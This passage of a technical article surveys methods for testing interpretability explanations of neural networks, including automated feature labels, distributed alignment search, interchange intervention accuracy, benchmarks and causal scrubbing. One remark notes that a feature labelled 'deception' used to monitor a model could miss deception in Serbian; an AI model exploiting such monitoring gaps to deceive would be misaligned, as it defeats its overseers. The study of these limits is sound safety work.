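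High scores could coexist with such errors because, as Huang and colleagues explain, each score came from only ten pieces of text, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in the sample. If a share $p$ of all texts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

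$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p.$$

With "2001" in one text out of a thousand, the score would miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time.

Testing the interventional claim required tasks whose answer depends on the labelled concept. For example, GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, and the tasks covered 27% of the labels. In a given layer, they swapped the neurons whose labels best matched the concept, starting with the top 1% and working up to all of them, and measured the interchange intervention accuracy.

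On most tasks, neurons picked by their labels had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. Neurons picked by labels about numbers did better than random, but far worse than those picked by a simpler method, which chose the neurons that fired most on the relevant words in the test prompts and least on the other words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this method accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Swapping every neuron in that layer also worked well, but this isn't evidence for the labels, because it copies everything those neurons encode about the source. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

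Some of the labels may still be true. If hundreds of neurons jointly represent a year, "fires on years" could be true of each of them even though swapping any one has no effect. But the result does refute a stronger reading that people might act on, namely that editing the neuron labelled "years" will change what the model does with years.

### Descriptions that include the output

Researchers have since moved much of this work from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. These features are similar to the ones that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude. Like a neuron's label, a label based only on the text that activates a feature leaves out the feature's effect on the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*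 (2024) describes a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but whose inputs have no simple description.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual labels with two kinds based on output. For the first, the researchers multiply the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a list of the tokens the feature promotes. For the second, they intervene by forcing the feature to a high value and recording which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns each list into a description.

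Each description then faced two tests:

- **Input:** Another model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five.
- **Output:** The researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, and do the same with two random features. A judge model reads all three sets of text and picks the one that fits the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

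Labels based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and labels based on output did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the methods gave the best results on both. One feature in their examples fires on text about business competition and makes the model write about war. The two fit together because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared an input-based and an output-based description for each of 100 features, and judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In the rest, the output description was more general or added a different aspect.

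Even so, the best methods passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features of the activations sent from layer to layer, and 45–50% for features inside the layers' neuron blocks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy. Their input test requires much less of a label than Huang and colleagues' observational claim does. The faulty label "the years 2000 and 2001" would probably pass it, because a few sentences with "2000" would be enough to raise the average.

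*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) extends the idea to models that process images. The method feeds the model a blank image, activates one feature, and asks the model to describe what the feature represents. Adding the images that most activate the feature improved the descriptions.

A label can also be wrong in a way that only an intervention makes obvious. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines a feature labelled "references to coffee" that acts on the token "coff", even when the word is not "coffee". Features at other layers have the same label but behave differently. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that the usual way to match a learned feature to a known one treats a direction and its exact opposite as equally good matches, although activating them would have opposite effects.

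Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason why observation falls short. Suppose a network's output depends on two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $h_2$ happens to be 0 on every text a researcher has collected. The rules

$$F=h_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad F'=h_1+5h_2$$

fit those texts equally well. But raising $h_2$ by 1 leaves $F$ unchanged and raises $F'$ by 5. They prove that this holds for a broad class of rules. If an edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which the observed texts never vary, no score computed from those texts can fix the size of the edit's effect, or even whether it is positive or negative.

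Experiments on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models tested predictions of whether removing a single feature would make the correct answer more or less likely. Predictions from a probe, which uses only correlations, got the direction right in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The probe may have done worse than chance because it looked only at the last token, and so predicted no change for features that fire elsewhere. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature that ranked first by observation barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

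Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the variation they had observed. Larger samples might narrow the gap. Observation is still a good way to find candidates, since the neurons with the most effect in Huang and colleagues' tests were those that fired on the right words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related case for interventions on text that describes whole activations.

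The result of a test also depends on the choice of intervention. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, apparently because other features also produced that behaviour. Amplifying the feature made its effect visible, but at strengths the network might never produce by itself. The same label can therefore pass an amplification test but fail a removal test, so a claim about what a feature "does" should specify the intervention.

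### Agents that write and test explanations

A researcher who gets an unexpected result can revise the explanation and design another experiment. Some systems now attempt this too. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one agent directs others that extract and explain features.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. They gave it parts of networks that human researchers had already studied on six tasks. The parts were mostly attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. In one task, the network should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each part, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments that included swapping activations, and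 revised its hypotheses, making about 14 tool calls in total.

Its explanations often matched the published ones, according to a judge model. But a simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass, did about as well. When the researchers asked about the Mary and John task, Claude also listed the heads and their roles from the published answer without running any experiments.

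Memory doesn't explain all of the systems' performance. When Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results, both systems did much worse once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture. Smaller amounts made little difference, which could mean that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern. A newer model might run better experiments, but it would probably also have been trained on more of the literature.

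Agreement with a published explanation is weak evidence because the publication can be wrong. The researchers propose a test that doesn't need a human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's predictions. They used this to score how well each system had sorted the heads into groups, with higher scores being better. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, the human experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The test can refute a grouping but not the description attached to it, so an agent could group the right heads and still describe their shared job incorrectly.

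### Whether ordinary language is too vague

Huang and colleagues doubt that natural language is a good medium for explaining networks. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only toppings. When people disagree about what a sentence means, they can ask the speaker, but they have nobody to ask about these labels. The researchers considered a restricted, more precise form of English, but concluded that if readers need training to understand it, an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better.

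A defender of ordinary language can reply that text can be as exact as code. "The network checks whether the first two objects match, checks whether the last two match, and answers yes if the two results are the same" leaves no more room for interpretation than the equations of the pairwise model. Huang and colleagues' experiment partly supports this reply. They turned hundreds of English labels into lists of test sentences, and a check by hand found that over 95% of the sentences were valid. However, they left out the ambiguous ones, where vagueness would have caused trouble.

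Writing the explanation as code would solve only part of the problem. A program specifies variables, values and rules, but not which of the network's activations hold the variables. It can also be too specific. For example, a program that adds three numbers has to add them in some order, even if the evidence doesn't favour one.

The reply seems right about what language can do, though the doubt still seems to apply to most labels written by AI systems. Vagueness does the most harm when someone decides what a label means after seeing the results, because almost any result can then count as a success. Writing down the test sentences and predicted outputs beforehand prevents this, whatever form the explanation takes. In automated tests, a language model usually decides what a label means, so a pass shows that the label works under that model's interpretation, which another reader may not share.

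### When two explanations are the same

Two exact explanations can be worded differently and still describe the same procedure, as "it adds the first two numbers and then the third" and "it adds the third number to the sum of the first two" do. Matching final answers are not enough to show that two explanations are the same, since the pairwise model and its rival give the same answers on all 16 inputs but describe different procedures.

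Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the pairwise model and its rival are different explanations, because the original small network implements only the pairwise model and the rewired one implements only the rival.

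Nobody can check every possible network, so they estimate equivalence from samples. Starting with two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks work the same way, either should be closer about half the time. Each of $n$ rounds makes this comparison once for each network, and $s$ counts how often the network's own variant is closer. The score is

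$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

It is 1 when the comparisons split evenly and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variant.

To test the score on networks whose procedures were known, the researchers wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They built 100 networks for each procedure. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways scored well above pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group as a whole and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

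They also compared GPT-2 models with models from another family, Pythia, on the Mary and John task. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different mechanisms for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This method can show that two networks probably share an explanation before anyone knows what the explanation is. It doesn't directly compare two sentences, and for real language models it depends on researchers correctly identifying which parts are irrelevant to the task.

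### Claims that hold for only some inputs

An explanation can be exact yet true for only some inputs. Earlier researchers studying the Mary and John task had described one head in a small Pythia model as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may be a fair description of the head on the original prompts, but nothing in it limits the description to those prompts.

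*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) measured a similar problem across languages. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert between them without changing a word. Karne selected features of Google's Gemma-3-27B that had labels about meaning, such as "political leaders", and fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. A feature that tracks the meaning should also fire on the Serbian translation. The table shows how often the features failed to fire at layer 53, the deepest layer tested.

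| Version of the same sentence | Features that failed to fire |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 34.6% |

Choosing features that already worked in English and Russian makes the gap between those languages and Serbian look larger. It can't explain the difference between the alphabets, because neither played a part in the selection. Karne also notes that a more general feature may fire in place of the missing one, so the model may not have lost the meaning. But anyone who used a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model could miss deception in Serbian, and the label would give no sign of this.

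Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret a hypothesized causal model that passes 70% of its interchange interventions. It could be mostly right or completely misleading. One that always passes when the base and source both come from a particular 84% of the inputs, and always fails otherwise, would score about 70%. So would one that fails at random on 30% of interventions.

Their solution is to combine several causal models and assign each a set of inputs. For example, a network might add $x$ and $y$ first when $x$ is at most 3, and $y$ and $z$ first when $x$ is between 4 and 6. Inputs that fit no detailed model go to a trivial one, in which the network adds all three numbers at once. This model is always accurate, but it makes no claim about intermediate steps. They call the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation the *strength* of the hypothesis:

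$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

A researcher can then choose a minimum IIA and look for the strongest hypothesis that reaches it. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. With a minimum of 100%, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. With a minimum of 80%, single models already covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

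The method gets this higher coverage by trying the swaps on every possible input and choosing each set according to where they succeed, which leaves no fresh inputs on which the combined hypothesis could fail. A set may also have no description shorter than a list of its members, unlike one defined by a rule such as "sums in which $x$ is at most 3". Somebody could propose such a rule after looking at half of the inputs and then test it on the other half, where it could fail.

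## Finding the variables and running the test in a language model

In the small network, anyone can see from the weights that $h_1$ and $h_2$ hold the result of comparing the first pair. In a language model, each layer computes hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, and nobody knows in advance which of them hold a given variable, if any do. Testing whether a language model carries the 1 therefore requires finding the carry before swapping it, and the search can produce misleading results.

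### The procedure

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding variables inside language models, and one of its test cases is carrying the one when adding numbers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first state an algorithm and then look for it in the activations.

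1. Choose the high-level model. For carrying, it computes a carry from the ones digits and uses it to work out the answer.
2. Build pairs of base and source inputs for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.
3. Choose a layer and a token position. Mueller and colleagues try each layer at a few hand-picked tokens.
4. Fit the alignment map on some of the pairs.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that played no part in the fitting.
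6. Run controls, such as the same swap with randomly chosen directions or the same search in an untrained network.

The second step determines how informative the final score can be. In one of the benchmark's pairs, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base needs a carry and the source doesn't, so copying the source's carry into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. The answer stays at 42 if the swapped activations are irrelevant, and becomes 77 if they contain everything about the source.

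With 38 + 44 as the source, both sums need a carry, so the hypothesis predicts 42 and an irrelevant swap also gives 42. Such pairs are common among randomly drawn sums. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random sums agree on the carry with probability $0.45^2+0.55^2\approx 0.505$. Swapping activations that do nothing would therefore score about 50%.

A good pair can also separate two hypotheses about what the same activations hold. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the answer is C. The source is another question, with options labelled K, B, Q and D, and its correct answer is the fourth option, D. When activations from the source are swapped into the coconut question, the model should answer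 A if they hold the position of the correct option, or D if they hold its letter.

Mueller and colleagues remove every pair in which the model gets either the base or the source wrong. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it means they describe only how the model succeeds.

### Distributed alignment search

In early tests, researchers matched each variable with a group of whole neurons, trying one group after another. This takes too long in a large network, and it fails when one neuron contributes to several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which addresses both problems.

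They explain the idea with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers yes if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. It gets all four inputs right. A natural hypothesis is that $h_1$ holds the first input and $h_2$ the second.

Suppose the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,1). Copying the source's first input into the base gives two 1s, so the hypothesis predicts yes. But copying the source's $h_1$ into the base run sets $h_1$ to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the network outputs no.

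The two inputs are both there, but each is spread across both units. Rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees in the other direction separates them:

$$y_1=h_1\cos 20^\circ+h_2\sin 20^\circ=x_1,\qquad y_2=-h_1\sin 20^\circ+h_2\cos 20^\circ=x_2.$$

Copying $y_1$ from the source and rotating back gives $h_1=0.60$ and $h_2=1.28$. These add up to 1.88, and the network answers yes, as predicted.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations at the chosen layer and token for the base and the source, each a list of $d$ numbers. $R$ is a rotation of this $d$-dimensional space, and $M$ is a matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to 0. The activation after the swap is

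$$h^{*}=R^{-1}\big(M R h_s+(I-M)R h_b\big).$$

The method rotates the base and source activations, takes the first $k$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back to get $h^{*}$. The network then finishes its run on the base input with $h^{*}$ in place of the original activation.

The high-level model gives the answer that this swap should produce, which we can call $y^{*}_{b,s}$. The loss is the cross-entropy

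$$-\sum_{b,s}\log P\big(y^{*}_{b,s}\mid b,h^{*}\big),$$

which is small when the network gives the predicted answers a high probability. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce it. The network's own weights stay fixed, so training can change only the alignment map.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network they had trained on the small network's task. The pairwise model reached an IIA of 100% for some settings. The best groups of whole neurons reached only 60% in a direct search, and 73% when the researchers chose the groups closest to the learned rotation. These scores come from the data used to fit the rotation, so they are weaker evidence than scores on separate test pairs.

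They also checked whether the variable they had found was a comparison. A subspace that stored the two objects separately could give the same results under the swaps, because later layers could compare them. They therefore trained a second rotation to find the identity of the first object within the subspace, and it scored about 50%, no better than chance. The result was different for BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", scored 100%. But the subspace could be split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%, so the network seems to have stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

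### The price-range experiment

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price and told it to say yes only if the price was between two given amounts. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

DAS requires someone to choose $k$, the number of coordinates a variable occupies, and Alpaca's activations have 4,096. Wu and colleagues developed *Boundless DAS*, which learns this number too. For a variable that occupies the first coordinates, coordinate $i$ comes from the source in the proportion

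$$m_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{(i-b)/\beta}},$$

where $b$ is a learned boundary. During training the researchers gradually lower $\beta$, so the mixture sharpens until coordinates below $b$ come entirely from the source and the rest entirely from the base. In successful runs, a variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates.

They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table shows each model's highest IIA across the layers and token positions they tested, and the approximate score with a random rotation.

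| High-level model | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket identity | The range as a whole | 72% | 60% |

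Swaps can tell these models apart. Suppose the base has a price of \$5 and a range of \$2–7, and the source has a price of \$3 and a range of \$4–9. The source's price is below its lower limit, and copying the result of that comparison into the base makes both boundary models predict no. Copying the source's midpoint of \$6.50 makes the midpoint model predict yes, because the base's price is within \$2.50 of it. Copying the whole range also gives yes, because \$5 is between \$4 and \$9.

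The results clearly favour the boundary models over the other two. The small difference between the two boundary models is less informative, because Wu and colleagues found that aligning two variables at once was harder. The learned rotations also worked in new conditions. A rotation trained on a range of \$5.49–8.49 scored 95% on a range of \$2.51–5.51, and scores fell only slightly when the researchers added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

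Still, the researchers could compare only the causal models they had thought of. They also point out that a low score doesn't prove a variable is absent, because the network might encode it in a form that no rotation isolates.

### The benchmark and newer methods

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues test every method on the same models, tasks and pairs. Researchers can also submit alignment maps for scoring on private test data. The table shows results for Meta's language model Llama-3.1 8B, including those for the method that Muratore and Mathis later proposed. Each number is the IIA at the best layer.

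| Variable | Random subspace | Whole activation | DAS | Muratore and Mathis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 31% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position of the correct option | 33% | 68% | 91% | 91% |
| Carry | 26% | 45% | 65% | 64% |

The "whole activation" column shows the results of copying the entire activation at the chosen layer and token, without searching for a subspace. This works as well as DAS for the letter of the answer, so DAS's perfect score there is not evidence that it has isolated anything. DAS does much better than this method for the position of the correct option.

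For the carry, DAS beats both controls, but Llama fails to give the predicted answer in about a third of cases. Llama may therefore compute something related to a carry, but a model in which it simply carries the 1 is at best a partly correct description of these activations. The numbers are somewhat uncertain because different versions of the benchmark paper give different arithmetic scores, as Muratore and Mathis note.

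Mueller and colleagues also looked for the variables in the features of sparse autoencoders, which worked no better than ordinary neurons. When the variable was the position of the correct option, a learned selection of features in Llama scored 65% at the best layer, while a learned selection of neurons scored 73%.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team entered two versions of DAS with non-linear functions added during training. On a task about facts such as a city's country, the best-layer score for Llama rose from 64% to 79%. On the carry, only one version has a reported score, and it matched DAS at 65%. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone credits such gains to the network, since a sufficiently flexible map could itself learn to compute the variable.

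Muratore and Mathis observe that IIA uses only the high-level model's final answer, so their method lets the experimenter replace the full algorithm with a list of possible answers for each input and a rule for how a swap should change them. In the multiple-choice task, the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. The method gets that position from the probabilities the language model gives to the source's options, and trains a subspace so that the swap reproduces it.

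With the same data and training budget, this worked about as well as DAS, and it needs no correct answers. That helps most when the language model is wrong. In a test on science questions with Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, some sources were questions the model had answered incorrectly. For these, swaps in the subspace found this way made the model give the source's wrong answer on the base in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The model's own answers therefore seem to be the better training target for explaining what it does.

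The method can also set a variable without taking its value from a source input. After joint training for this purpose, Gemma-2 answered as if the correct option were in the chosen position 94.8% of the time. When the method set the carry in a sum, the model's answer matched the chosen value only 63.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Listing the possible answers for the carry also requires solving the sum, so setting it without a source input saves the experimenter little work.

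These methods are trained and scored only on answers, so a good score for a carry would show that the activations affect later layers as a carry would. Showing how earlier layers computed the carry from the ones digits would require separate variables and swaps.

### Reading a score of 85%

To judge a reported IIA of 85%, a reader needs to know what a useless swap would score. In the two-input network above, an account that always predicts "no" matches 12 of the 16 possible swaps of the first input, or 75%. The incorrect hypothesis that $h_1$ holds the first input matches 15, or 94%, because it fails only on the pair worked through above. An IIA of 85% on a task like this would therefore be a poor result.

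How good an IIA score is also depends on the highest score anyone could expect. Alpaca answers only 85% of the price questions correctly, so a causal model that always gives the right answer can usually reach an IIA of about 85%. IIA can be somewhat higher when a swap corrects a mistake, as it was for the left-boundary model. In MIB, the researchers removed the examples the model got wrong, so an IIA of 85% there leaves 15% of swaps unexplained.

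One way to combine the two limits, which Wu and colleagues use to colour their charts, is to rescale the score so that a random rotation counts as 0 and the model's task accuracy as 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-\text{random rotation}}{\text{task accuracy}-\text{random rotation}}.$$

This gives roughly 1.1, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5 for the four hypotheses, in the order of the table. The last two look much weaker than you might expect from 70% and 72%.

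Swapping the whole activation is another useful comparison. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, this swap scores 99% for the position of the correct option at the best layer, so a learned subspace that scored 85% would have missed some of the information about position. In Llama, where swapping the whole activation scores 68%, the same 85% would be good evidence that the subspace separates the position from other information.

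The search itself can also produce a high score. A large network has many directions, and gradient descent may find one that happens to push the output the desired way. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights and found that it could raise the IIA above chance once the hidden layer was much larger than the input. When Wu and colleagues tried this with an untrained copy of LLaMA, the model that Alpaca is based on, the IIA reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. But those alignments scored 0% in the new conditions where Alpaca's alignments had succeeded. A trained network should score clearly higher than an untrained one, ideally on inputs unlike those used for fitting.

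Finally, the failures may have something in common. If a carry hypothesis failed mostly when the ones digits added up to 9 or 10, the network might be using an approximate sum, which would be least reliable near the threshold for carrying. Scattered failures might come from an imperfect alignment map.

Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces in Gemma-2 for the position of the correct option, using questions with letter labels, then tested them on questions with digit labels. When only the source had digits, 92–96% of swaps produced the predicted answer. When the base had digits and the source had letters, only 45–49% did, although the model answered 95% of questions with digits correctly. The model presumably also relies on something else when it has to answer with a digit, which tests using only letters would have missed.

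Wu and colleagues looked separately at 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered incorrectly. The boundary hypothesis still reached 71% on these, and the best layers and positions were much the same as before. This suggests that Alpaca usually compares the price with both limits even when its final answer is wrong.

### How many swaps are enough

An IIA is an estimate from a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out how to attach a guarantee to it. If the number of swaps is fixed in advance, the true score is within $\varepsilon$ of the measured one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

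$$n\geq\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At 95% confidence, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 738 swaps, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400. With 1,000 swaps the margin is about 4 points, so the difference between 65% and 64% for the carry could be due to chance.

This formula doesn't cover an experimenter who watches the score as it comes in and stops when it is high enough. Asiaee's solution is a *confidence sequence*, a range that is valid at all stages of the experiment at once. The simplest version needs wider margins, about 9 points after 1,000 swaps. A better version imagines a gambler betting against each possible true score, using only earlier results to choose the bets. If that score is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the method rules out any score at which this happens. The range shrinks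 quickly when the results are consistent. In a test on simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, the betting method needed 64 swaps to certify that one of them scored at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

Picking the best of many results creates a similar problem. Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers with 1,000 swaps each and reports only the highest score. One correction Asiaee suggests is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error among the layers, which raises the margin of error from about 4 points to 6.

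The guarantee also applies only to the kind of swap the experimenter sampled. For the same simplified digit network, the IIA was 99% when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct because they measure accuracy at different swap rates. As Asiaee acknowledges, no amount of sampling can show that the chosen measure captures the network's real mechanism.

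### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a different test called *causal scrubbing*. The experimenter makes only the replacements that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true, and checks that the network's behaviour stays the same. An interchange test instead checks whether changing a high-level variable changes the output as predicted.

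According to the pairwise model of the small network, all that matters about the first pair in the input (1,1,0,1) is that it matches. The experimenter can therefore replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from (0,0,1,0), where the first pair also matches. The output is still no, as the model predicts.

The two tests sometimes disagree. Consider a false account of the small network, treating everything after the first hidden layer as one step:

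- $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold a copy of all four digits, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ hold another.
- The output step compares the first digit with the third, using the first copy, and the second digit with the fourth, using the second copy. It answers yes if the two results agree.

Like the rival model discussed earlier, this account gives the right answer for every input. But the hidden units can't hold such copies, because they don't distinguish (0,0,0,0) from (1,1,0,0).

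The account nevertheless gets a perfect score under causal scrubbing. The experimenter may replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ only with values from an input that has the same first copy. Since that copy contains all four digits, the only such input is the original one. The same is true of $h_3$ and $h_4$. Every permitted replacement is therefore identical to the original value, so the output never changes.

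The account fails an interchange test. It implies that swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ should replace only the first copy, so its predictions are the same as the rival model's and match only half of the swaps.

A false account can pass an interchange test that changes only one variable at a time, as early versions did. For example, suppose a network has five identical units that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it answers yes if at least four of the checks pass. A false account would still pass the test if it described two of the units as checking only that the number is at least 5, two as checking only that it is at most 10, and one as checking both.

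Swapping any single unit never exposes the error, because the network still gives the base's answer, as the false account predicts. Suppose instead that the input is 7 and a causal scrubbing experiment replaces the values of the two supposed "at most 10" units with their values for 1. The account permits this because 1 and 7 are both at most 10. In the network, however, both units switch to no, leaving only three that output yes, and the answer changes, so causal scrubbing rejects the account. Newer interchange tests can also swap both units together and would catch the error too.

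Causal scrubbing can still create some combinations of values that an ordinary interchange test can't. If two later steps use the same activation, causal scrubbing makes a separate copy for each, so each step can receive a value from a different input. This can reveal additional errors, but the computing time may grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. The standard score compares average results before and after the replacements, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Interchange tests avoid this by scoring each swap separately.

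Both methods usually check only the network's output, so an explanation can pass even if it includes invented steps, as long as those steps never affect the answer. If a network always gives the same output, for example, an explanation with any number of invented intermediate steps could pass both tests. Catching invented steps requires comparing the intermediate variables too, as the full definition of causal abstraction does.

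## What a passing score leaves undecided

An account that fails a fair interchange test is wrong about the network, at least for the alignment map the experimenter used. A pass is harder to interpret, because a conflicting account might pass too. This can happen when the test is too easy, or when the alignment map is flexible enough to make almost any account fit.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

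Researchers usually test a few accounts that they came up with themselves. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a much wider search in networks small enough for a computer to check exhaustively. One network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and see whether either is true. The researchers searched the neurons for the intermediate steps of two XOR algorithms and found 159 alignment maps with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

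They also searched in the other direction. They deleted parts of the network to find sub-networks, or "circuits", that still computed XOR perfectly, then worked out which logical steps the remaining neurons could be performing. They found 85 such circuits and 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

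Some of these explanations are compatible with each other. The researchers count the same algorithm in two locations as two conflicting explanations, but a network could compute a step twice, which would make both locations right. Two different algorithms can also both score 100%, which is more troubling. XOR probably makes this easier because, apart from some random noise, it has only four inputs and so only 16 pairs of base and source. The rival account of our small network also matched every swap when the second and third digits were always equal.

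When the researchers made the task harder by training networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, for up to four functions. Preferring simpler explanations still left more than one, and the researchers doubt that one extra component is a good enough reason to reject an explanation. They suggest requiring a causal justification for any part of the network that an explanation leaves out, and testing the explanation against several criteria.

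Even that might not always leave only one answer. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

It is unclear how far these counts apply to language models. The researchers tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were again only three neurons wide.

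### A map that can fit any algorithm

The maps in those experiments were simple. They sorted the activations of one or more neurons into those that meant 0 and those that meant 1. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complex as anyone likes. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

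1. The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer merges inputs, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give that answer, with no tie.
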